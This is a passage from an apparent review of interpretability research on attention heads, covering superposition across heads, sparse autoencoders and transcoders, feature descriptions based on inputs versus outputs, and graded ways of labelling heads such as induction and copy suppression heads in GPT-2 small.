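Superposition across heads would mean that some behaviours appear only when several heads are considered together. For example, one head might copy information from every earlier noun, while another attends only to plural nouns and writes the negative of the same information. Where their attention weights match, the contributions from plural nouns cancel and the pair moves information only from singular nouns, which neither head's attention pattern shows on its own.

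In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described Anthropic's attempts to find out whether real language models do this. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. Their main tool was the multi-token transcoder, a network that learns to imitate an attention layer using 100,000 features. Each feature detects something at an earlier token, moves it to a later token and writes a fixed vector there. To decide where to move it, the feature $f$ uses its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns:

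$$A^{(f)}_{ij} = \sum_h c_{f,h}\, A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

The weights $c_{f,h}$ come from training and can be negative, so one feature could represent the pair of noun heads in the example above.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these networks on an 18-layer model, then trained others in which each feature could use only one head. For the same reconstruction error, the restricted networks usually needed two to four times as many active features. Their features also looked worse, and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers called this a "moderate update" towards superposition across heads.

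Jermyn and colleagues also looked for representations that span layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors from layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to express a vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error, and the team took this as significant evidence of representations shared across layers.

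Both results could arise simply because several heads do the same job independently. A network that ties each feature to one head would then have to learn that job several times. Similarly, if induction heads in layers 4 and 10 both move the word "board", one shared feature can replace two, which alone would halve the number of features. Each head would still make sense by itself, and its name could be a good one.

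By the end of the update, Jermyn and colleagues were more confident that superposition occurs across both heads and layers. But in May 2026, Luger and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They wanted to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any single head but clear from a few heads together, which would rule out the more mundane explanation. The line-breaking heads in Haiku 3.5 do something complex together, but they don't qualify because each is interpretable on its own. Another convincing case would be a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active.

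### Splitting a layer's output into features

Researchers can look for units that aren't confined to single heads, whether or not heads share behaviours. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this for every layer of GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*.

Before a head applies $W_O$, it has a weighted average of value vectors, which is 64 numbers long in this model. Kissane and colleagues joined these vectors from all twelve heads in a layer into one vector $z$ of 768 numbers. They then trained an SAE to write it as

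$$z = \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(z)$ is the feature's activation, which is never negative and usually zero. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon$ is what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Because the SAE sees the whole layer, a feature can belong to one head or to several. To find out which, Kissane and colleagues cut each direction $d_i$ into twelve slices, one per head, and compared their lengths. Head $k$'s share of the feature is

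$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If the slices for two heads have lengths 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest are zero, the heads' shares are 57% and 43%.

In most layers, an average of 15 to 21 features were active at a time. Replacing the real output with the SAE's reconstruction avoided 76% to 99% of the extra loss caused by zeroing the output, depending on the layer. People who inspected 30 random features per layer could interpret about 80% of them. The features are therefore a useful description of what the layers write, though they miss some of the computation and some remain unnamed.

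### What the features showed about GPT-2 small

For each of the model's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues listed the ten features with the largest share and checked whether they had anything in common. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so the researchers estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

This often-quoted estimate rests on people's judgement of whether features are related. Kissane and colleagues admit that they may have overlooked a common pattern in some heads, so their abstract's "at least 90%" is too strong. The answer selection head in Haiku 3.5 shows how such a pattern could be missed, because its features looked unrelated until Luger and colleagues compared them through the head's own weights. Differently named features are a reason to suspect that a head is polysemantic, but the head may treat them all alike.

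Head 10.2 appears to do at least two tasks, and some of the evidence for this doesn't depend on the SAE. Its top features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and predicts the strings of characters at the end of web addresses. Kissane and colleagues built a set of texts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. On both sets, ablating 10.2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer. An ablation test on either task alone would therefore have supported a name that left out the other task.

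The features also helped to explain why GPT-2 small has several induction heads that seem redundant. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both labelled induction heads, but the top features of 5.1 were mostly for cases where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. Kissane and colleagues tested both heads on random tokens with matches of different lengths. The induction score of 5.1 rose from below 0.3 for a single matching token to over 0.7 for longer matches, while 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with a single token.

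They then took real passages with longer matches and replaced one token so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The usual test on repeated random tokens would not show this difference because almost every token in the second copy follows another matching token. "Long-prefix induction head" is a better name for 5.1, and it still applies to the whole head. The features suggested the distinction between the two heads, and ordinary scores then confirmed it.

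In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, by contrast, the features revealed something that the heads' names don't. Wang and colleagues had found that the induction heads pass on a signal about the position of the first "John", but not how the signal represents that position. Three features in layer 5 suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after the "and" in "Mary and John".

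To test this, Kissane and colleagues patched in the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from sentences with different names and extra filler text that changed all the distances. As long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of the gap between the two names' logits, measured against zeroing these outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. "Position signal" therefore described the original experiments fairly, but it suggested a more general sense of position than the heads seem to use.

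### One behaviour in hundreds of pieces

An induction head can copy almost any token, so its OV circuit has to write a different vector for "board", "cat" and thousands of others. An SAE feature always writes along the same direction, so Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a particular token. The one for "board" activates at the second "black" in a passage that has already mentioned a blackboard, and almost all of its strong activations fit this description. Each feature is easy to name accurately, but a list of several hundred names obscures the possibility that the model is performing one operation.

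Luger and colleagues raise this objection against three methods that all give each feature a single output direction. They think behaviours like copying and succession might be better understood whole. The methods differ mainly in how they treat attention:

- SAEs on attention outputs start after the heads have attended, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did.
- Multi-token transcoders combine the original heads' attention patterns, so they show where information moves but don't explain the patterns either.
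- Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns new QK circuits of its own.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these heads are cleaner and narrower versions of familiar types, including induction heads and successor heads. But their QK circuits can be as complicated as those of ordinary heads, so it may still be hard to explain when a Lorsa head writes its output, even if that output is easy to name.

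One way to regroup the pieces is to cluster features that use similar combinations of heads. Jermyn and colleagues tried this after finding that many induction features in their transcoders used nearly the same combination. They expected a few large clusters for behaviours like copying and many small ones for narrow associations between particular words, but the sizes varied smoothly, with no natural break. By this measure, at least, the boundary between one behaviour and the next may be partly the researcher's choice.

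Luger and colleagues expect that a good decomposition would split the line width head into three features and leave the answer selection head as one. That one feature would need many output directions, and researchers have little experience describing such features. Perhaps most behaviours need only two to six dimensions, which people have interpreted before, but some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

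A newer approach divides the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of two vectors:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A correction term makes the sum exact. Training optimises the pieces so that the model needs as few of them as possible on any given input. To check that the rest are unnecessary, the method ablates them in the combinations most likely to damage the output, because pieces that are harmless to remove one way may matter when removed another way.

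In the attention layers, these pieces typically span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues break down previous-token behaviour this way, and also describe a pair of pieces that detects "it" with a verb like "is". In this model, a name like "previous-token head" may therefore cover only part of a mechanism that runs through several heads. A behaviour can involve several heads that are each easy to interpret, so this may not be the example of superposition that Luger and colleagues asked for. The model is also tiny by current standards. But the pieces add up to the model's own weights, whereas an SAE or a transcoder is a separate network that imitates part of the model and may reach the same result differently.

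### What a feature responds to and what it does

Dividing heads into features doesn't solve the problem of naming. The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses that include single neurons, directions in activation space and parts of circuits. Even after researchers agree on a unit, they can describe it either by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on the output.

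Most automated descriptions of a feature are based on its inputs. A language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and writes a phrase that covers them, which can miss how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to text about business and competition but, when amplified, makes the model more likely to write about war. Neither the inputs nor the effect alone would suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which seem to be what the feature is for.

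One study compared the usual method of describing a feature with two methods based on outputs. One multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. The other amplifies the feature while the model reads random text and records which tokens' logits change most. In each case, GPT-4o mini turned the evidence into a short description.

The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the feature, then did the same with two random features. A judge model was given only the description and the three sets of text, and had to pick the set that came from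 the described feature, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed. The columns concern different models, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Basis of the description | Input test, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Output test, SAE features in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 85.6 | 49.2 |
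| Tokens its direction promotes | 71.2 | 56.5 |
| Tokens that change when it is amplified | 74.0 | 54.9 |

Descriptions based on inputs were better at predicting inputs, and those based on outputs were better at predicting outputs. This held across the other models and types of feature. Combining all three sources usually gave the best results on both tests. But the output scores are low, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy.

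They also read the input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 features side by side. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. All of these descriptions had passed both tests, so bad descriptions can't explain all of the disagreement.

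Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in Gemma 2 separately on what activates them and how they affect the output. They first used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce one of them when the feature is amplified. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were high in the early layers, output scores were high in the late layers, and both were low in the middle layers.

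Their examples also show that a feature with an output score near zero can still affect the output. A feature in layer 8 had "primary" and its variants at the top of its list, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature was promoting a word that tends to follow the ones on its list. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. Someone who wanted the model to mention primary schools less might reasonably choose the layer 8 feature by its label, but would have to test what it does.

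Choosing features by output score improved steering, the practice of pushing a model's text towards a concept. Arad and colleagues report scores two to three times as high as a published benchmark's original figures. The gain was smaller in their own runs, where filtering by output score raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

Neurons raise the same difficulties. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, recount an early project in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 at predicting their neuron's activations. One likely reason is that some neurons are polysemantic. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) therefore divides each neuron into several "channels" and describes those instead. If a channel is a real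 part of the neuron, removing it should stop the neuron from responding to one concept while leaving its other responses intact.

Some recent tools treat what activates a neuron or feature separately from how it affects the model's output. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt to describe the text that activates a neuron and another to describe the continuations it promotes or suppresses. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find features for a given concept, gives separate scores for how selectively a feature responds and how well it steers the model. But Feldhus and Kopf conclude that most automated measures are still correlational.

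Like a feature, a whole attention head has an input side and an output side. Its QK circuit determines where it attends, and its OV circuit determines what it writes. A prefix-matching score measures only where the head attends, just as a list of the passages that activate a feature shows only when the feature is active. Naming heads by this score alone would give the same name to an induction head and to a head that attends to the same token but suppresses it.

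## Stating a label by degree, scope and evidence

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how strongly a head exhibits the behaviour it is named for. Olsson and colleagues scored heads on a continuous scale, probably on purpose, since the heads they studied formed a continuum. Publishing only a list of the heads that pass a cut-off discards most of the measurement.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports prefix-matching scores of 0.93 for head 5.5 of GPT-2 small, 0.35 for head 10.0 and 0.28 for head 10.6. With a cut-off of 0.3, heads 5.5 and 10.0 are induction heads and head 10.6 is not, although the score for 10.0 is much closer to that for 10.6 than to that for 5.5. The cut-off also separates a name mover (10.0) from one of its backups (10.6).

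People still need cut-offs for decisions such as which heads to ablate. But the right cut-off depends on the decision, and other researchers can choose their own only if they have the scores.

### Two meanings of degree

"How much of an induction head is it?" can mean either how reliably the head performs induction where it would help, or what share of the head's overall behaviour is induction. Suppose that induction would help at 200 of 10,000 positions in ordinary text, and that two invented heads behave as follows.

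| | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|
| Positions where it performs induction | 180 | 100 |
| Positions where it does something else | 1,620 | 25 |
| Reliability (share of the 200 chances it takes) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of its activity that is induction | 0.1 | 0.8 |

People who evaluate classifiers call these two quantities recall and precision. Head P is the better starting point for tracing how the model continues repeated passages, because it performs induction at almost twice as many of the positions where induction is possible. Head Q is the better one to ablate to reduce copying with few side effects, because P does something else at nine positions for every one where it performs induction. As a summary of what the head does, "induction head" is roughly right for Q but badly wrong for P. Averaging the two quantities gives 0.5 for P and 0.65 for Q, which would rank Q first even for someone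 tracing repeated passages, who needs P.

The prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens estimates reliability for one kind of input. Induction applies at almost every position in the second copy, so head P would have little opportunity to do anything else and would look like an excellent induction head. Estimating what share of the head's activity is induction requires ordinary text and some way to account for the rest.

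### Dividing up a head's attention

One way to estimate the share is to sort a head's attention by where it goes. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) does this for all 1,024 heads of the open model Mistral 7B, at 102,400 positions in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens. It assigns each head's attention to one of twelve operations, such as attending to the current token, the previous token, tokens a certain distance back, or the token that induction would pick out. It leaves out attention sinks, the tokens that heads attend to when there is no useful information to move.

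For the median head, the largest operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. Naming a typical head in this model after one of the listed operations would therefore leave out most of what it attends to.

A typical head may still have fewer than four unrelated jobs, because many of the operations are distances. A head that always attended to the subject of the sentence would spread its attention over several distances while doing only one thing. The measure also counts only a head's attention, not its effect.

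*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) allows more flexible descriptions by expressing the rule for where a head attends as a short computer program. It then compares the program's attention pattern with the head's real one. The score is intersection over union, which is the overlap between the two patterns divided by everything either one covers. The best programs averaged 99%, but a substantial fraction of heads scored below 60%.

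The researchers also replaced heads with their programs. The better the overlap, the less the replacement harmed the model's predictions, so the score captures something the model relies on. They could replace up to 30–40% of the heads, starting with the best matches, before the model got worse at answering questions. But the programs, like prefix-matching scores, describe only where heads attend, not what they write.

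### Deviation from a head's average behaviour

Adler and colleagues instead measure how far a head's output differs from the output expected if only the words in a text mattered, not their order or context. They call this expected output the head's mean field.

To calculate it, they run the model on about 2 million tokens of web text. For each pair of common tokens $s$ and $t$, they record $W_{st}$, the average attention that $s$ gives to $t$ when $t$ is present. They also record $\mu_t$, the average vector that the head would write after attending to $t$. For a text $X$ that ends in $s$, and in which no token repeats, the expected output is

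$$\hat z_{sX} = \sum_{t \in X} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}\; \mu_t$$

If the text has three tokens with averages of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Shuffling the earlier tokens would leave the expected output unchanged. The deviation in this text compares the direction of the expected output with that of the real output $z_{sX}$:

$$D_{sX} = 1 - \cos(z_{sX}, \hat z_{sX})$$

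To rank heads, Adler and colleagues first average the real and expected outputs over all the texts that end in $s$. They then compare the averages and take the mean over tokens:

$$\bar S = \operatorname{mean}_s \left[\,1 - \cos_c\!\left(\bar z_s,\ \bar{\hat z}_s\right)\right]$$

The subscript $c$ means that whatever is common to all values of $s$ is subtracted first. The table gives $\bar S$ and the prefix-matching score for some of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

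| Head | Rank by deviation | Deviation | Prefix matching | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.412 | 0.00 | Moves information about position |
| 5.2 | 6 | 0.344 | 0.00 | "Content mover" |
| 5.5 | 9 | 0.288 | 0.93 | Induction head |
| 9.9 | 11 | 0.262 | 0.45 | Name mover |
| 10.6 | 13 | 0.258 | 0.28 | Backup name mover |
| 6.9 | 15 | 0.257 | 0.92 | Induction head |
| 10.10 | 20 | 0.246 | 0.15 | Backup name mover |

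Several heads that researchers already knew to use context rank near the top by deviation, which is some evidence that the measure works. But deviation doesn't measure induction. Heads 10.6 and 6.9 have almost the same deviation but very different prefix-matching scores, and the eight heads with the highest deviation all score 0.02 or lower on prefix matching. In Pythia-160M, the rank correlation between the two measures peaked at 0.71 around the time induction heads formed, then fell, which Adler and colleagues attribute to other heads also beginning to use context.

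A head with a low deviation can still have a clear job. In any one text, the mean field predicts a previous-token head badly, because it spreads attention over many tokens while the head attends to just one. Averaged over many texts, though, the head's output reflects only which tokens tend to come before which, and the mean field captures that. Previous-token heads therefore have a low $\bar S$ and rank near the bottom, even though "previous-token head" is one of the most accurate names in use.

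The measure also helps show why a head depends on context. Adler and colleagues split the deviation into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to unusual content at the tokens the head attends to. Attention accounts for 0.17 and content for 0.11 in head 5.5, compared with 0.08 and 0.18 in head 10.6. This fits the roles in the table, since an induction head attends to a token because of what came before it, while a name mover copies from positions where earlier layers have added information about the text.

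"Content mover" is a much weaker label than the others. Adler and colleagues gave it to four heads after looking at the passages where each head's deviation was largest, and they don't claim that their descriptions of the heads are complete or highly accurate. For head 9.8, the deviation matched the document's topic in all top eight passages, but those passages don't show what the head does elsewhere.

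### Learned gates

A head's importance can also be a matter of degree. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They keep the model's weights fixed and train the gates to make the model better at predicting the right answers to a task.

A gate near 1 is ambiguous after this training, because the head may help with the task or may simply make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore add a small pressure on the gates. They minimise

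$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G)\;-\;\lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the right answer and $G_{\ell,h}$ is the gate for head $h$ in layer $\ell$. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate, and they limit its range so that the task remains the main influence. They first train with $\lambda = 0$. From that starting point, they train once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes the gates towards 1 and gives $G^+$, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them towards 0 and gives $G^-$. Only the gates of heads that don't matter should follow the pressure both ways.

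| Role on the task | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

A head with gates of 0.95 and 0.10, for example, scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and about 0.86 for irrelevance.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On grammar tasks, 63.0% of heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5, and 25.6% had a facilitation score that high. On mathematics, the figures were 39.0% and 52.6%. They also ablated heads in order of their scores. As expected, removing facilitating heads made the right answers less likely, removing interfering heads made them more likely, and removing irrelevant heads changed little.

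However, the same head often got a different role when Nam and colleagues repeated the training from another random seed. In the instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, 72.8% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on grammar in at least one of ten runs, but only 0.7% did in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 74.4% and 18.3%. Nam and colleagues suggest that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, any of which is enough for the task, so one run may keep a head and discard its substitute while the next does the opposite. A score from a single run is therefore weak evidence of a head's role, and a label should include the number of runs that support it.

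The scores also don't measure how much a head contributes. The pressure on the gates is small, so a head that helps only slightly may keep its gate near 1, as an indispensable head would. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds heads that matter without showing what they compute.

In a variant of the method, Nam and colleagues set tasks such as making nouns plural in two formats, one with ten examples and the other with a written instruction and a single example. They trained the gates on five tasks to preserve performance in one format and destroy it in the other, then tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was making nouns plural, gates trained to preserve the ten-example format reduced accuracy in that format from 98% to 92%, and accuracy with instructions from 98% to zero. Gates trained to preserve the instruction format separated the two poorly, since accuracy with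 instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. Some heads evidently matter much more for one way of presenting a task than for another, so the format belongs in the label.

Later work has adopted both the gates and the three roles. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses them to try to correct a model's overconfident mistakes. In such work, an "interfering" head is one that harms performance on the task that supplied the training data. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small would probably look interfering on indirect object identification (IOI), although it improves the model's predictions on ordinary text.

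### Entropy over concepts

In *DeAR*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly measured the specialisation of attention heads in the last four layers of the image encoder in a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They used an existing method to list the phrases that best describe each head's output. The list for head 10 in layer 12 includes "A charcoal gray color", while the list for head 0 in the same layer is about places, such as Barcelona and Texas.

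They then grouped the phrases by meaning, which produced 12 clusters, and chose five for their analysis: colour, shape, texture, object and location. If $p_j$ is the fraction of a head's phrases that are closest to cluster $j$, the head's concept entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

A head whose phrases all belong to one cluster has an entropy of zero. Nine phrases about colour and one about shape give an entropy of 0.47 bits, and phrases spread evenly over five clusters give 2.32 bits. The paper calls low-entropy heads "attribute heads", high-entropy heads "generalization heads", and the rest "mixed". Its main text gives no cut-offs between these roles, so a reader can't tell how close a head is to a boundary.

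The labels were meant to help adapt CLIP to new tasks without damaging what it already did well. The researchers added trainable tokens for the five attributes and used each head's role to decide which of these tokens it could exchange information with. The harmonic mean of accuracy on the training classes and accuracy on new classes was 82.7%, compared with 80.7% when they shielded every head from the added tokens and 80.9% when they shielded none. This shows that treating heads differently can help. To show that the entropy scores had picked the right heads, the researchers would also need to compare this result with one from assigning the same roles to heads at random.

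Concept entropy is close to the second meaning of degree, but it depends heavily on the choice of phrases and clusters. Each phrase goes to the nearest cluster even if it fits none of them well, and every phrase counts equally, however much of the head's output it describes. A head can also apply one operation to many concepts. The answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 seems to identify relevant content of many kinds, so an entropy over topics would make it look unspecialised.

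### The share of an effect that a description explains

The measure that McDougall and colleagues used for head 10.7 comes closest of all these to showing how much of what a head does fits its name. By that measure, copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's direct effect. The figure is calculated from KL divergence, which is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel each other out as they can in the loss recovered by causal scrubbing.

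The 76.9% figure is still easy to misread. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If 23.1% of the divergence remains unexplained, the typical error in the logits is about $\sqrt{0.231} \approx 0.48$ times the change that ablation causes. By that standard, the description matches the head's output to within about half its size, which sounds much less impressive than 76.9%, so any percentage in a label has to come with the quantity it measures.

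The figure also depends on how researchers turn a description into an intervention. If McDougall and colleagues had let the head draw on 10% of earlier tokens instead of 5%, the score would probably have been higher, but the description would have been less specific. The method is also limited in practice because it needs a precise description, which most named heads don't have.

### Objections to graded labels

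A graded score on narrow inputs is no more complete than a yes-or-no label on the same inputs. Head 5.5's score of 0.93 comes from random tokens, and measuring it more precisely would not show how the head behaves on newspaper prose. Reporting the inputs with each score and testing more than one kind of input would address this. Even random tokens can require more than one score. For example, the score for head 5.1 in GPT-2 small depends on how many tokens in a row match.

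Scores from different tests aren't on one scale, either. Adler and colleagues show this for function-vector heads. They chose ten heads in Gemma 2 2B by deviation from the mean field and another ten by activation patching. On each of six tasks, the two sets shared two or three heads. They then added the summed outputs of each set to prompts without examples. For naming capitals, the heads chosen by patching produced the right answer 91% of the time and those chosen by deviation 1% of the time. For translating words into French, the heads chosen by patching were right 0% of the time and those chosen by deviation 38%. Because each measure fails on a task where the other works, neither can be a rough version of the other.

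Combining such scores into one number would also let good results on some tests hide failures on others. Quirke found groups of heads with a selective effect in 13 of 18 combinations of model and question type, but none of the heads he tested passed the transfer test. It is better to list the results separately and compare heads only on the same test. Converting scores to percentiles doesn't make them comparable across tests, because a head can be in the 95th percentile for a behaviour that every head in the model shows only weakly.

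The strongest practical objection to graded labels is that people need short names. An argument about a circuit of 26 heads is hard to follow if each head comes with a paragraph of qualifications. A good short name can also connect findings that had seemed separate, as "copy suppression" did. But a paper can state the full graded label once, where it introduces the head, and use the short name afterwards. The short name should include the model and head number, as in "copy suppression head 10.7 of GPT-2 small", so that anyone who sees it elsewhere can look up the full label.

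### A label written out in full

Head 10.7 is a good candidate for a full label because McDougall and colleagues studied it so thoroughly.

| Part of the label | Head 10.7 |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small |
| Inputs | OpenWebText, with further tests on IOI sentences |
| Behaviour | When earlier parts of the model predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit |
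| Reliability | Not measured directly; when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it lowered most in 78% of cases |
| Share | Copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's direct effect on predictions, measured by KL divergence against mean ablation |
| Mechanism | The QK circuit matches the predicted token with its earlier occurrence, and the OV circuit writes against the token the head attends to |
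| Tests passed | In the weights, 95.7% of tokens match themselves best in the QK circuit, and 98.9% are among the 5% that the OV circuit lowers most when the head attends to them; on IOI sentences, the head responds as predicted when the name movers are missing |
| Unexplained | When the head attends and how strongly, the rest of its direct effect, its effect through later components, and why training produces it |
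| Other models | Similar behaviour in GPT-2 Medium and some Pythia models, where the mechanism is unknown |

The label specifies that a copy suppression head responds to repeated words the model is about to predict. Someone who has only the name might expect the head to suppress every repeated word, and would not know that the evidence about the mechanism comes from one small model. With the label, a researcher who plans to ablate a similar head in Pythia can see that the behaviour is a reasonable guess there but the mechanism is not established.

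The reliability row is the weakest. The 78% covers only cases where the head already attends strongly to a token, so it doesn't measure how often the head suppresses a token when the model is about to copy one.

"Induction head", the label for head 5.5, is the more familiar of the two names, but it has much less evidence behind it and different information is missing. Its reliability is 0.93 on repeated random tokens and about 0.43 on real passages where only a single token matches. The row for its share would be empty because nobody has measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary text comes from induction. Under mechanism, we could write only that the head's output helps later heads find the position of the repeated name in IOI sentences, and that Wang and colleagues did not check its weights.
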